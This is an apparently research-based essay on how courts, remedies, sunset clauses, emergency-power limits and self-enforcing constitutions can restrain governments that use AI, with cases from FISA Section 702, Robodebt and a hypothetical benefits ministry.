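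The CJEU has since given courts a way to examine the trade secrets behind automated decisions. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. A court had ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the score, and the new case arose from the attempt to enforce that order, according to Inventa. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) requires an explanation that lets the customer understand and challenge the decision, and handing over a complicated formula is not enough. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* (2025) describes how a company that claims a trade secret must show it to the court or the data protection authority, which decides how much the customer may see.

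When a judge inspects a model in private, the person affected by the decision is not there to notice errors about her own life. A judge looking at the weights in the ministry's model would not realise that Ms Lind's extra money was back pay. The court could reduce this problem by appointing an independent expert who may question her without revealing the formula.

### Why judges defer to the executive

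Even when a judge has all the evidence, she may defer to the government, which means accepting its judgement in place of her own. One reason is that agencies know more about their subject. Under *Chevron* (1984), American federal judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, until the Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, although they may still find an agency's view persuasive.

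If Ms Lind's claim arose under American federal law, *Loper Bright* would help her only with whether back pay counts as regular income, which is a question about the statute. How accurately the software detects irregular income is a question of fact, and judges still defer heavily to agencies on those. In 2025, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, the Supreme Court told judges to defer substantially to agencies' factual and technical choices in environmental reviews. An agency can therefore gain by passing off a legal choice as a technical one. If the ministry argues that its model simply learned to treat back pay as a raise, the judge should treat that rule as the ministry's reading of the law and decide whether it is correct.

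O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether courts should still defer to the executive if AI gives them as much expertise. Deference probably makes less sense than before when the dispute is about statistics and the court has the data, since a judge could have a model recalculate a ministry's error rate over a weekend. But AI tools also make mistakes. In 2025, two federal judges, in New Jersey and Mississippi, withdrew rulings full of errors that came from their staff's use of AI. And if a judge consults a model privately, neither side can respond to its output. It would be fairer for a court-appointed expert to run the tool and give both sides the results.

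Courts defer to the government on security mainly because it has secret information, a judge's mistake could get people killed, and voters can hold a president responsible but not a judge. The government's expertise is a lesser reason. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on travel from several mostly Muslim countries after asking little more than whether the ban had a plausible connection to national security. The D.C. Circuit reasoned similarly when it left it to the Pentagon to weigh the risks of using Anthropic's model.

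These arguments still apply even if judges have better software. But a judge can enforce procedures without second-guessing anyone's assessment of military risk. She does not need to understand air defence to see that a required signature is missing or that the army ran an unapproved version of the software.

### A million decisions and one lawsuit

Suppose the ministry's software wrongly stops 50,000 payments a day, and a judge needs two weeks to issue a temporary order. By then 700,000 households have lost their money. Advance notice would help more than a faster judge. If each stoppage took effect only 30 days after the ministry told the claimant, the judge could act before anyone lost a payment.

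The Supreme Court has insisted on adequate notice in at least one urgent case. In 2025 the government gave Venezuelan detainees in Texas about 24 hours' notice before it planned to deport them under an 18th-century wartime law. In *A.A.R.P. v. Trump*, the Court found this plainly inadequate and temporarily protected everyone in the proposed class, though no judge had yet approved the class.

Six weeks later the Court made it harder for judges to protect people who have not sued. President Trump had ordered agencies to deny citizenship to some children born in the United States, and three trial judges had blocked the order nationwide. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Court held by six votes to three that these "universal" injunctions probably exceed judges' powers. A judge may give the plaintiffs complete relief, but may extend it to other people only when the plaintiffs' own relief requires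 it. The majority relied on the remedies that English courts could grant in 1789.

There is also a practical argument for the ruling. If opponents of a lawful policy sue before 20 judges, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly blocking it, the chance that at least one does is about 64%. This can delay a good government for a long time. But suppose the ministry's software wrongs a million people and 2% of them sue. Even if all 20,000 win, the other 980,000 get nothing. At five hours a case, the lawsuits would also occupy about 60 judges for a year.

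The US Social Security Administration followed such a policy before it had any AI. In the early 1980s it removed nearly half a million people from its disability rolls. When appeals courts rejected its reading of the law, it often paid the person who had won and went on applying the same reading to others. Many people got their benefits back only by appealing one at a time, and Congress changed the law in 1984.

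Software makes it easier for an agency to obey a court ruling only for the people who sued. An agency with thousands of caseworkers might find it simpler to follow the ruling in every case than to keep track of who sued. A program can reliably apply the court's rule to a list of 20,000 people and the unlawful rule to everyone else.

### How far can class actions fill the gap?

In a class action, a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, and the judgment covers them all. Within two weeks of the *CASA* decision, a federal judge in New Hampshire provisionally approved a class of the children the citizenship order would affect and blocked the order for all of them.

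Automation can make class actions easier to bring. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court rejected a class of about 1.5 million women who accused the company of discrimination, largely because thousands of local managers had made the pay and promotion decisions. When a program applies one rule to everybody, the class has the common question that those women lacked. In 2016, about 4,000 disabled adults in Idaho won a class action over a faulty formula that the state used to set their care budgets. Decisions made with a language model are harder to challenge as a class, since the agency can argue that the model weighed each person's file separately. The class would then need to show that the same instructions or flaw affected all of them.

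Class actions also have gaps:

- Congress has barred most class-wide injunctions against the way the government enforces certain immigration laws, so people facing the same unlawful detention policy may have to sue individually.
- A class can win damages only for members who have suffered a concrete harm. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency's software had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible terrorists or drug traffickers because their names resembled names on a government list. Only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to other businesses could recover damages for the false label. People with a secret government risk score could face the same obstacle.
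- The government can pay off the few people who sue before a judge approves the class, much as Australia did with individual debts under Robodebt.

*CASA* left open one other route, a federal law that tells courts to "set aside" unlawful agency actions. Judges have long read this law as allowing them to cancel a rule for everyone, and the Supreme Court did not decide whether they are right. Whether this route works against an AI system could depend largely on whether a judge treats the system's instructions as a rule. The ministry might describe them as internal settings. Congress could prevent this by stating in law that any instruction an agency's software applies to the public is a rule that courts can set aside.

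### Which remedies would help?

The law could suspend a decision while someone challenges it. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court required a hearing before the state ended welfare payments, because a poor family could not wait. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court let the government stop disability benefits first and hold the hearing afterwards. The Court weighed what the person could lose, the risk of error, how much extra procedure would reduce that risk, and the burden on the government. In Germany, an objection generally suspends an official decision, with exceptions for tax demands and urgent police orders.

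Suspending a decision until a challenge is heard costs money. Suppose 1,000 people challenge the stoppage of a benefit, 250 of them are entitled to it, and a hearing takes three months. At €600 a month, continuing the payments gives €1.35 million to people who are not entitled to them. If the ministry recovers none of this, suspension is worth the cost as long as three months without rent money does more than €5,400 of harm to each of the 250 households, which an eviction could easily do. Suspension suits decisions that take something away, but it would make no sense to let anyone halt an air defence system by filing a complaint.

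Ms Lind needs to know the reasons for a decision before she can tell whether to sue, so a duty to give reasons matters before a lawsuit as well as during it. American courts judge an agency by the reasons it gave when it acted, a principle from the *Chenery* case of 1943. They occasionally reject reasons that are not genuine. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court found that officials had contrived their explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census.

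Because a language model can easily make up explanations, the law should require reasons that somebody can test. It could require the ministry to name the rule it applied, the facts it relied on, and the smallest change in those facts that would have reversed the result. Ms Lind would learn from her letter that the software counted €900 from March as monthly pay, and that she would have kept her benefit if it had counted the money once. She would see the mistake immediately. An auditor could check whether the explanation was true by running the system again with the changed facts.

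When the records are missing or incomprehensible, the outcome may depend on who has to prove what. English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. Between 1999 and 2015, more than 900 people who ran local post offices were convicted in cases that used figures from Horizon, the Post Office's faulty accounting system. They had little chance of proving what was wrong with software they could not inspect.

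Reversing the burden of proof in every case would go too far, because anyone could challenge a correct decision and hope that the ministry had lost a file. The CJEU took a narrower approach in a 1989 Danish case about equal pay. If a pay system is completely opaque and women earn less on average, the employer has to prove that the system is not discriminatory. Similarly, the ministry could be required to prove that it stopped benefits lawfully if its log is incomplete or if opposition districts lose benefits unusually often. A ministry with good records could do this easily, so ministries would have a reason to keep them.

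Damages are a weak deterrent when few victims sue. Suppose a ministry unlawfully stops a million payments of €500 each. If 2% of the victims sue, and each gets the €500 back plus €2,000 in damages, the ministry pays €50 million and keeps €450 million. It would have to pay each of them €25,000 to cancel out its savings. A class action that returns everyone's money works better. Damages are most useful for harm that repayment can't repair, such as the loss of a home, but Americans often cannot get them from the federal government because it has legal immunity. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether Congress should create a right to sue for money when the government violates people's rights with AI. The money would still come from taxpayers rather than the minister.

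O'Keefe and colleagues also ask whether the executive's AI could comply with court orders automatically. It could probably comply with a simple order to stop. The judge would sign the order digitally and identify the rule and the group of cases it covers. The software would check the signature and pause those cases. Officials could ask the judge to clarify the order but could not restart the software themselves. An order to reconsider Ms Lind's claim fairly is much harder to automate, because somebody has to decide what fairness requires.

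Automatic compliance has risks too. A forged signature could stop a million pensions, so orders to halt payments should need confirmation from a second court official. A minister who intends to defy the courts could have engineers remove automatic compliance from the system, but if the court holds its own copy of the log, the judge could identify and summon those responsible.

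## Do sunset clauses and emergency limits hold?

A sunset clause ends a power automatically unless its supporters win a vote to renew it. Nobody has to sue first, as they must before a court can stop an unlawful program.

### Who has to act?

Expiry matters a great deal in the United States, where many people can block a bill. Suppose Congress has let a welfare department's AI stop payments without an official's approval, and the president wants to keep that power. Once the power expires, the president needs a new bill to restore it, and opponents have many chances to block that bill.

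| | Permanent law | Law that expires |
|---|---|---|
| If Congress does nothing | The power continues | The power ends |
| Senators who can block a change | 34, by upholding the president's veto of a repeal | 41, by keeping a renewal from reaching a final vote |
| What the other side needs | Two thirds of both houses | 60 senators, a majority of the House and the president's signature |

Gersen (2007) points out in *Temporary Legislation* that temporary and permanent laws differ only in whether they lapse or continue when the legislature does nothing. This default matters because passing any law is so hard. A minority of senators who can block a bill can preserve a power granted by a permanent law, but can end that power if the law needs renewal.

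The US Constitution has always contained one such limit, which bars Congress from funding the army for more than two years at a time. Alexander Hamilton argued that this would force members to say in public whether the country still needed an army and give the opposition a regular chance to raise the alarm. In the first Congress, some members saw no need for expiry dates because a later Congress could repeal any bad law. Elbridge Gerry replied that the president or a single house could block the repeal.

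Gersen is not sure that Hamilton was right. Legislators may pass a bad law more readily if they think it is temporary, then renew it with less scrutiny than they would give a permanent law. Each renewal also gives interest groups another chance to lobby, and politicians another chance to make demands of those groups. Kysar (2011) is more critical in *Lasting Legislation*, and denies that expiry dates tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. Gersen still favours temporary laws for newly recognised risks, about which legislators have the most to learn. He was writing about terrorism, but government AI fits that description well.

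Sunset clauses can also end protections. A US ban on certain assault weapons lapsed in 2004 because Congress did not renew it. A legislature that fears bad rulers should set an expiry date for the powers it grants and make the safeguards around those powers permanent.

### Two surveillance powers that lapsed

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let US agencies collect foreigners' calls and messages from American companies without a separate court order for each target. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) gives an official estimate of 349,823 targets in 2025. The agencies also pick up messages from Americans in touch with those targets, and the FBI can search these messages without a warrant. Congress passed Section 702 in 2008 with an automatic repeal date and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's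 *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025).

The deadlines led to some concessions. In 2024 Congress wrote the FBI's procedure for approving searches about Americans into law. The bureau counted 119,383 of those searches in 2022 and 7,413 in 2025, although it had started to tighten its rules before the new law. The count may also be too low. In March 2026 the surveillance court objected to search filters that let analysts reach Americans' messages without the approvals and records the law requires, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* (2026). The government had until 13 September to publish the ruling or a summary, and six weeks later it had published neither.

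The next deadline came in April 2026. The House rejected a five-year renewal, blocked an 18-month one and agreed only to a short extension, as Kim (2026) reports in *House approves short-term extension of key surveillance law*. On 29 April the House passed a three-year renewal by 235 votes to 191. To win over reluctant Republicans, the Speaker had added an unrelated ban on a government digital currency, which the Senate's Republican leader had already called unacceptable, according to KIOS's *House extends a controversial spy tool, but Senate path is unclear* (2026). After one more extension, a motion to take up the bill failed in the Senate on 5 June by 47 votes to 52, with seven Republicans joining the Democrats against it (CBS News). On 11 June the House rejected a three-week extension by 198 to 218, according to Townhall's *Foreign Surveillance Vote Fails in House Despite Trump's Push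 for Extension* (2026), and the power lapsed the next day.

Many Democrats refused to renew the power because President Trump had chosen Bill Pulte, the head of a federal housing agency, as acting director of national intelligence. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, calls Pulte a loyalist. Under a permanent law, his critics would have had to pass a repeal bill, probably with two thirds of both houses to override a veto. The expiry date let them reconsider the power once they saw who would hold it.

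But the surveillance continued, because existing court authorisations stay in force until they expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026). The court had reportedly approved a year of surveillance in March, so the agencies can continue until 17 March 2027, nine months after the lapse. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* (2026) reports that the new intelligence director, Jay Clayton, testified in November that collection had not fallen substantially. Two Republican committee chairs had asked the administration to draft an executive order, "if necessary", to fill the gap. A president who can replace an expired law with his own order has little reason to bargain for its renewal.

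The lapse has still given reformers leverage. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, wants a renewal before the new Congress meets because he expects "a very different 702" afterwards. Some supporters of renewal want to attach it to the annual defence bill. Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026) announces a letter from 27 groups opposing this, because members would have to accept the surveillance or vote against the whole defence bill. By 18 November negotiators had not settled the question. Trump has said he opposes any renewal without his elections bill. Gersen was right to worry about bargaining, because neither that bill nor the digital currency has much to do with foreign intelligence.

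The repeal also removed a protection for Americans abroad, because it covered all of Title VII of the surveillance act, including the requirement that agencies get a court order before targeting them.

Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the FBI obtain business records in terrorism and spying investigations, lapsed more completely. It expired on 15 March 2020. The House had passed a renewal by 278 votes to 136, and in May the Senate passed an amended version by 80 to 16. Large majorities in both houses wanted to keep the power in some form, but Trump threatened a veto and the houses never agreed on a text. The FBI could still use the power in investigations it had already opened.

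### Emergencies that presidents renew

Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a president who declares an emergency can use special powers in more than 100 other laws. Each emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. This is a sunset clause only in form, because the president who holds the powers also decides whether to keep them. Jimmy Carter declared an emergency over Iran in November 1979, and his successors were still renewing it 45 years later. In October 2025, Rozenshtein counted more than 40 emergencies still in effect.

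Congress could originally end an emergency by a vote of both houses, which the president could not veto. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), a deportation case, the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot change people's legal rights without sending the measure to the president. Congress amended the emergencies law in 1985 to comply. Since then, Congress has needed the president's signature or a two-thirds vote of both houses to end an emergency.

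In 2019 President Trump declared an emergency to get money for a border wall that Congress had refused to fund. Both houses voted to end it, by 245 to 182 and 59 to 41. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House then voted 248 to 181 to override him, well short of two thirds. Congress has ended only one emergency by resolution, the Covid emergency in 2023, and President Biden signed that resolution.

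Rozenshtein suggests a sunset clause that would end emergency powers after 30 or 60 days unless Congress passed a law to continue them. *Chadha* does not prevent this, but he doubts that any president would sign it. A clause that took effect after the next presidential election might have a better chance, since neither party would know whose president it would restrain.

A government with a safe majority in the legislature can renew its own powers even when the law requires a vote. Britain's Coronavirus Act of March 2020 set a two-year limit and required a House of Commons vote every six months. The Commons kept the powers by 330 votes to 24 in September 2020, after a 90-minute debate, and by 484 to 76 the following March. Members had to keep or reject the temporary powers as a whole. Most of these powers ended on schedule in March 2022. But ministers had imposed the lockdowns mainly under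 a 1984 public health law with no expiry date, so a vote against the Coronavirus Act would have left the main restrictions in place.

### Rising majorities

The Yale law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed a stronger rule in "The Emergency Constitution" (2004). A president or prime minister could act alone for a week or two. A simple majority of the legislature could then extend the emergency for two months. The next two-month extension would need 60% of the votes, the one after that 70%, and every later one 80%.

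In a chamber of 100 members where the governing party has 55 seats, the rule would work like this if everyone votes:

| Extension | Votes needed | Votes needed from the other 45 members | Members who can end the emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 51 | 0 | 50 |
| Second | 60 | 5 | 41 |
| Third | 70 | 15 | 31 |
| Later | 80 | 25 | 21 |

The governing party could keep the emergency going alone for about ten weeks, but it would need the support of more than half of the opposition to continue it past six months. Under current American law, 34 loyal senators can keep an emergency going for as long as the president likes.

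The drawback, also visible in the last row, is that twenty-one members could end powers that the country still needed, or ask for something unrelated in return for their votes. Ackerman accepts this risk because he thinks a grave enough danger would persuade nearly everyone. That is less plausible when the evidence is secret than when the danger is visible, so he would give opposition parties a majority on the committees that oversee the emergency. The supermajority rule does nothing if the ruling party already has 80% of the seats.

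A government can also avoid the rule by using a different law. South Africa's constitution requires a 60% vote for every extension of a state of emergency after the first. In March 2020 the government instead declared a "state of disaster" under an ordinary statute that let a minister extend it every month without a parliamentary vote. The state of disaster lasted until April 2022. Rising majorities therefore need to apply to specific powers, such as detention without trial, whatever name the government gives the situation.

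### Could AI make emergencies permanent?

Rozenshtein fears that AI will create threats that never end. In his example, a foreign adversary uses AI to attack American power grids, banks and water systems. The president responds with AI that monitors all network traffic and screens financial transactions. The attack may be over in 48 hours, but the monitoring stays, and the next attack adds to it. The president's own AI systems might also judge whether the danger has passed.

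He argues that the constitutional system worked because past emergencies were rare and ended. But he also counts more than 40 emergencies that are still in effect, which suggests that, in law, they often did not end. Most of these continuing emergencies support sanctions on foreigners, so few Americans notice them. AI could make a permanent emergency much more intrusive at home, because the government would no longer need thousands of analysts to watch everybody's payments.

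Repeated attacks would also weaken Ackerman's rule. If each attack counted as a new emergency, the government could start again with a simple majority every time. A legislature could prevent this by counting the total days a government has used emergency powers. For example, once a government had used them for six months in any three-year period, every further extension would need an 80% vote.

The courts have recently been less deferential than Rozenshtein expected. He used Trump's tariffs as an example of emergency power. Trump had declared trade deficits a national emergency and taxed imports under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, decided in February 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the act does not authorise tariffs.

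The ruling was only a partial check. The Court decided what the statute allowed and did not rule on the emergency declaration itself. By then importers had paid well over $100 billion in tariffs. Trump quickly announced new tariffs under a trade law that limits them to 15% and, unless Congress extends them, to 150 days, so the ruling moved him from a power he could renew himself to one with a real time limit. Judges would have much less basis for blocking AI surveillance in an emergency if a statute clearly allowed it.

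### Expiry dates for software

Forethought wants sunset clauses, among other safeguards, for any government-run AI project. Suppliers replace their models often, so the legislature's approval could end with each major model version.

Renewing approval every time a model changes would require too many votes. If each of the 445 high-impact uses that US agencies reported for 2025 changed models twice a year, Congress would face 890 renewals, or about six for every day the House usually sits, and members would approve them unread. It would be better to keep these votes for systems that can take away people's money or freedom, or use force, and to let an independent auditor clear new models for the rest. A ministry might keep an old, faulty model to avoid a vote, so each approval also needs a fixed end date.

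A second tool is an access key that expires. The system would check for a valid digital certificate each morning, and a court official would issue a new one only after the legislature had renewed the power. Collection under Section 702 continued after the law lapsed, but a system with an expiring key would stop unless somebody tampered with it. Officials who control the computers could still remove the check, but they would have to break the law and might leave evidence.

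Expiring keys can also cause accidents. In December 2018 an expired certificate in Ericsson's equipment left millions of O2 customers in Britain without mobile data for most of a day. A government system should give months of warning before its key expires, and the key should never expire because of a clerical mistake.

Ending a power does little if the government keeps what the power produced. American agencies can generally keep unreviewed Section 702 data for up to five years, and AI will be able to find more in it each year. An expiry clause should therefore require the government to delete the data, along with any model trained on it. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made the photo app company Everalbum delete face recognition models built with users' photos. But a bad ruler could use a legal duty to delete data to destroy evidence, so the auditor should receive the logs before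 anyone deletes anything.

### When nobody is left to do the work

Whether a sunset clause holds depends on what happens after the power ends. *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* argues that renewal depends on how acceptable key legislators find the permanent policy that would apply if the temporary one expired, not on the temporary policy itself. If a ministry has replaced its staff with AI, it may have no workable arrangement to return to.

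In a hypothetical case, Ms Lind's ministry pays housing benefit to a million households a month. It once had 5,000 caseworkers, who handled 200 households each, but now has an AI system and 250 caseworkers. An audit before the renewal vote finds that the system wrongly cuts 20,000 payments a month. If the ministry still had its old staff, the legislature could let the system's authority lapse without anyone going unpaid. But 250 caseworkers can handle only 50,000 households, so a lapse would leave 950,000 without money in order to protect 20,000. Almost any decent legislator would vote to renew, and the minister knows it, so he has little reason to fix the system.

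Threatening to let the authority lapse does not help much either. Quandt reports in *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* that sunset laws in American states work best when the threat of expiry is credible. A bad ruler can destroy that credibility by dismissing the staff before asking for renewal. If the ministry could train 300 caseworkers a month, it would need almost 16 months to rebuild its staff.

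The legislature can reduce the problem by choosing what expires. If only the power to stop or reduce payments lapses, the software keeps paying everyone, and the 250 caseworkers review as many doubtful cases as they can. Some people will receive money they are not entitled to, but nobody loses their rent money. The ministry, which decided to dismiss the staff, bears most of the cost. The same approach works for many coercive powers. If an agency's authority to profile citizens ends, the lack of profiles does not harm those citizens.

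It does not work for a service that people need every day, or for air defence. Those systems need a fallback, such as an older model the auditor has already approved, a second supplier or a reserve of trained people. The reserve can be smaller than the old workforce, because the ministry could repeat everyone's last payment automatically and use caseworkers only for new claims and changes. If those affect 150,000 households a month, 750 caseworkers would be enough. At €60,000 each, they would cost €45 million a year, or €3.75 a month for each household receiving payments.

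Somebody also has to test the fallback. Once a year the ministry could switch off the AI in one district for a week and count how many claims staff complete without it. The minister should not run this test himself, because a failure would help him argue that the country can't do without his system. The auditor could choose the district and the week, and the law could bar the ministry from dismissing more caseworkers until it passes the test.

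## What makes a ruler obey the constitution?

Expiry dates, court orders and audit reports restrain a ruler only if he does what the law says. In *The Federalist 48* (1788), Madison called written limits on the branches of government "parchment barriers" and argued that they were not enough by themselves. Virginia's constitution separated the three branches clearly, but the state's former governor, Thomas Jefferson, complained that the legislature could take over the work of the other two because they depended on it for their pay. In Pennsylvania, an official council that met in 1783 and 1784 found that the legislature had violated the right to a jury trial, changed judges' salaries and passed public laws without printing them first.

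Madison feared the legislature more than the executive in a republic like the American one. He thought an executive's powers were so simple and narrow that any attempt to exceed them would be obvious and therefore fail. That view was reasonable when a governor had to send orders to people, but it is less convincing when a minister can change who receives benefits by editing a program's instructions.

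A constitution is self-enforcing when those in power obey it because they would be worse off if they broke it. Usually this is because citizens and officials would act together against a ruler who broke it, and AI could make it harder for them to do so.

### A ruler and two groups of citizens

In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997), the political scientist Barry Weingast describes the problem as a game between a ruler and two groups of citizens. The ruler can violate the rights of both groups, one, or neither. Each group then decides whether to resist, and the violation fails only if both do.

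Cason and Mui (2012), in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*, turned this into a laboratory experiment with payoffs of their own. A victim loses 6 points and the ruler gains 3, because confiscation destroys half of what the ruler takes. A ruler who attacks only one group gives 1 of the 3 points to the other group to buy its support. Resisting costs something whether or not it works. If that cost is 1 point, an attack on group A has these results, compared with a ruler who leaves everyone alone:

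| Group A | Group B | Ruler | Result for A | Result for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives in | Gives in | +2 | −6 | +1 |
| Resists | Gives in | +2 | −7 | +1 |
| Gives in | Resists | +2 | −6 | 0 |
| Resists | Resists | The attack fails | −1 | −1 |

B does better by giving in, whatever A does, so A expects no help and gives in too. A ruler who attacks both groups at once takes a bigger risk, because each group would rather lose 1 point by resisting together than 6 by giving in. A group then does better by resisting if it sees more than a one-in-six chance that the other will join in.

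B has more reason to help A if the game continues, since B could be the next victim. B loses 2 points today by helping. If helping would save B from losing 6 points later, B should help once it thinks its chance of becoming a victim is above one in three. But the groups also have to agree on what counts as a violation. A written constitution has no force of its own, but it can give them a shared list of violations, so that each knows when to act and expects the other to act too. Weingast (2005) argues in *The Constitutional Dilemma of Economic Liberty* that such agreements often follow a crisis.

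Officials face a similar problem, because a police officer who refuses an unlawful order is much safer if her colleagues refuse too. Dragu and Polborn argue in *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law* (2013) that well-known human rights laws help officials predict how their colleagues will respond to such an order. Governments therefore have a reason to publicise the limits on their own power, though bad rulers have a reason to keep them vague.

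In the experiment, repeated play helped less than Weingast's theory suggests. Leaders still attacked one group and rewarded the other at least half the time. They also remembered which rewarded players had resisted, and attacked them next. When the experimenters shuffled the players' labels each round so the leader could not identify earlier resisters, the rewarded players were significantly more likely to resist.

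Letting the players privately tell each other whether they intended to resist also reduced attacks substantially. The rewarded player's stated intentions mattered most, and they coordinated resistance better than the record of past rounds did. Players in a laboratory don't risk prison, so we can infer little about real governments from the size of these effects. But the two results are relevant to AI, because it could help a ruler identify resisters and read their messages.

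### England after 1688

Weingast's main historical example is England's Glorious Revolution. In the early 1680s, Charles II used the courts and local government against the Whigs, and most Tories accepted this because they benefited. His brother James II then turned on the Tories as well. Leading members of both parties invited William of Orange to invade, and James fled. The Bill of Rights of 1689 listed things a monarch could not do, such as raising taxes without Parliament's consent. According to the Hoover Institution's explainer on PolicyEd (2022), monarchs now had to protect people's rights to keep the throne.

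Weingast and the economic historian Douglass North had already argued, in "Constitutions and Commitment" (1989), that the new limits made the Crown's promises believable. Earlier kings had forced subjects to lend them money and sometimes failed to repay it. After 1688 Parliament controlled taxation and could refuse to fund a king who broke his word. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, which suggests that lenders expected to be repaid.

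Other historians are less sure that the constitution explains the borrowing. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh found in 2006 that the interest rate Britain paid stayed high and unstable for decades after the revolution. The economist Jared Rubin, in *How Rulers Rule with Dr. Jared Rubin*, looks further back to explain Parliament's strength. He and Avner Greif argue that the Tudor monarchs had weak claims to the throne and turned to Parliament to support those claims. In both explanations, though, the monarch needed something Parliament could refuse, either money or recognition.

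### Why parties weaken the rivalry between branches

Madison expected members of Congress to defend Congress against the president. In "Separation of Parties, Not Powers" (2006), the law professors Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argue that political parties upset this expectation almost from the beginning. A senator's career depends much more on how her party does than on how powerful the Senate is. When one party holds both the presidency and Congress, its members in Congress have little reason to restrain the president. When different parties hold them, the two branches become rivals again, as Madison wanted, but because their parties are rivals.

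The Senate's second trial of Donald Trump, in February 2021, fits this argument. He was accused of inciting an attack on the senators' own building, so they had an unusually strong institutional motive to convict him. All 50 senators in the Democratic caucus voted to convict, but only 7 of the 50 Republicans did, leaving the total 10 votes short of the required two thirds. Some Republicans said the Senate could not try a former president, so party loyalty may not explain every vote.

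Schliesser (2025), in *No (Despotic) Kings, but maybe Constitutional Monarchy?*, thinks the American presidency makes the problem worse because the same person is head of state, runs the government and civil service, leads a party, and raises its money. In Jefferson's Virginia, the governor and judges depended on the legislature, whereas today many legislators depend on the president for endorsements and campaign funds.

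In Weingast's game, the president's party is often the group that receives the extra point. Its members can still change sides. On the night of South Korea's martial law, 18 members of President Yoon's party voted with the opposition to end it. But safeguards should not depend on such defections, or on voters dividing the government between the parties.

### What AI changes

Rulers have always needed other people's money and work. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) argues that the number of supporters a leader needs determines whom his policies benefit. Suppose a ruler has €1 billion to spend, either on cash for his essential supporters or on hospitals worth €3,000 to every citizen. If he needs a million supporters, each would get €1,000 in cash, so they prefer the hospitals. If he needs only 1,000, each would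 get €1 million, so they prefer the cash.

AI that replaced soldiers, officials and taxpayers could reduce the number of people a ruler needs and remove a reason for him to accept limits. In *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, Myerson (2008) argues that a leader is tempted to break his promises to the people who helped him win power. Followers will take risks for him only if they can hold him to those promises, so he needs a council or court where they can judge him. A leader who relied on AI systems would not have to promise them rewards, so he would have less reason to accept such a council.

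The best evidence about rulers who don't need taxpayers comes from oil states, and it is disputed. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross found that oil wealth was associated with less democracy, but Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged this finding in 2011 after following individual countries over long periods. No government yet depends on AI for revenue the way some depend on oil, so the claim that AI will free rulers from needing taxpayers is conjecture.

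There is stronger evidence that AI makes surveillance cheaper and more useful to rulers. In 1989 the East German secret police had about 91,000 employees and roughly 180,000 informants, together about one for every 60 people in the country. Software can now do much of that watching. "AI-tocracy" (Beraja et al., 2023) reports that Chinese local governments bought more facial recognition after protests, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. Surveillance can show rulers who resisted, which is the information leaders in Cason and Mui's experiment used to pick their next victims.

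Citizens also need to see a violation and know that others have seen it. Censors in China seem to understand this. In 2013 Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found that the censors often left harsh criticism of the government online but deleted posts that might bring people together to act, even when those posts supported the government. AI could make it easier to apply the same policy to private messages.

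AI could also help a ruler hide violations by dividing them up. If a welfare minister cut housing benefit by 20% in every opposition district on one day, there would be protests. Software could instead cut benefits for a few hundred households at a time, with a different believable reason in each letter, and each household might never learn that it was one of thousands. No government is known to have done this deliberately. But the Dutch childcare benefits scandal makes it plausible, because parents there fought their cases for years before the public saw the pattern.

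AI propaganda could persuade citizens that the ruler had not violated the constitution, or that the victims deserved it. In a June 2026 preprint, "AI systems out-persuade expert humans", Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters, and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. But people had agreed to have those conversations, while a ruler's propaganda has to reach people who distrust him and can hear other views. Ruben Enikolopov, Maria Petrova and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya found that in Russia's 1999 election, the availability of the only independent national television channel lowered the vote for the government's party by about 9 percentage points. A ruler with persuasive AI would therefore probably gain more if he also controlled what else people could read and watch.

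These effects could reinforce each other. A ruler who watches everyone can find the people propaganda failed to persuade, and one who needs few staff can punish them with little risk that the staff will refuse. But citizens will have AI too, and a government that relies on software can fail in ways that people notice quickly. Nobody knows yet which effects will be larger, and the answer probably depends on whether a country has courts and a free press.

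### Can voters still remove a bad government?

Popper judged a constitution by whether people can get rid of a bad government without bloodshed. He wanted election day to be a "Day of Judgment", and quoted Pericles' remark that few people can originate a policy but everyone can judge it. For an election to work this way, voters need information about what the government did, their votes must count, and the loser must leave office. AI can threaten each of these conditions, but to different degrees.

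| Use of AI | What it could do | Can a later election correct it? |
|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | Persuade voters to keep a bad government | Usually, if opponents can still campaign |
| Surveillance of the opposition | Help the police to arrest or blackmail organisers | Only if enough of them remain free |
| Checks on who may vote | Remove more of one side's voters from the lists | Perhaps not, because the same people stay off the lists |
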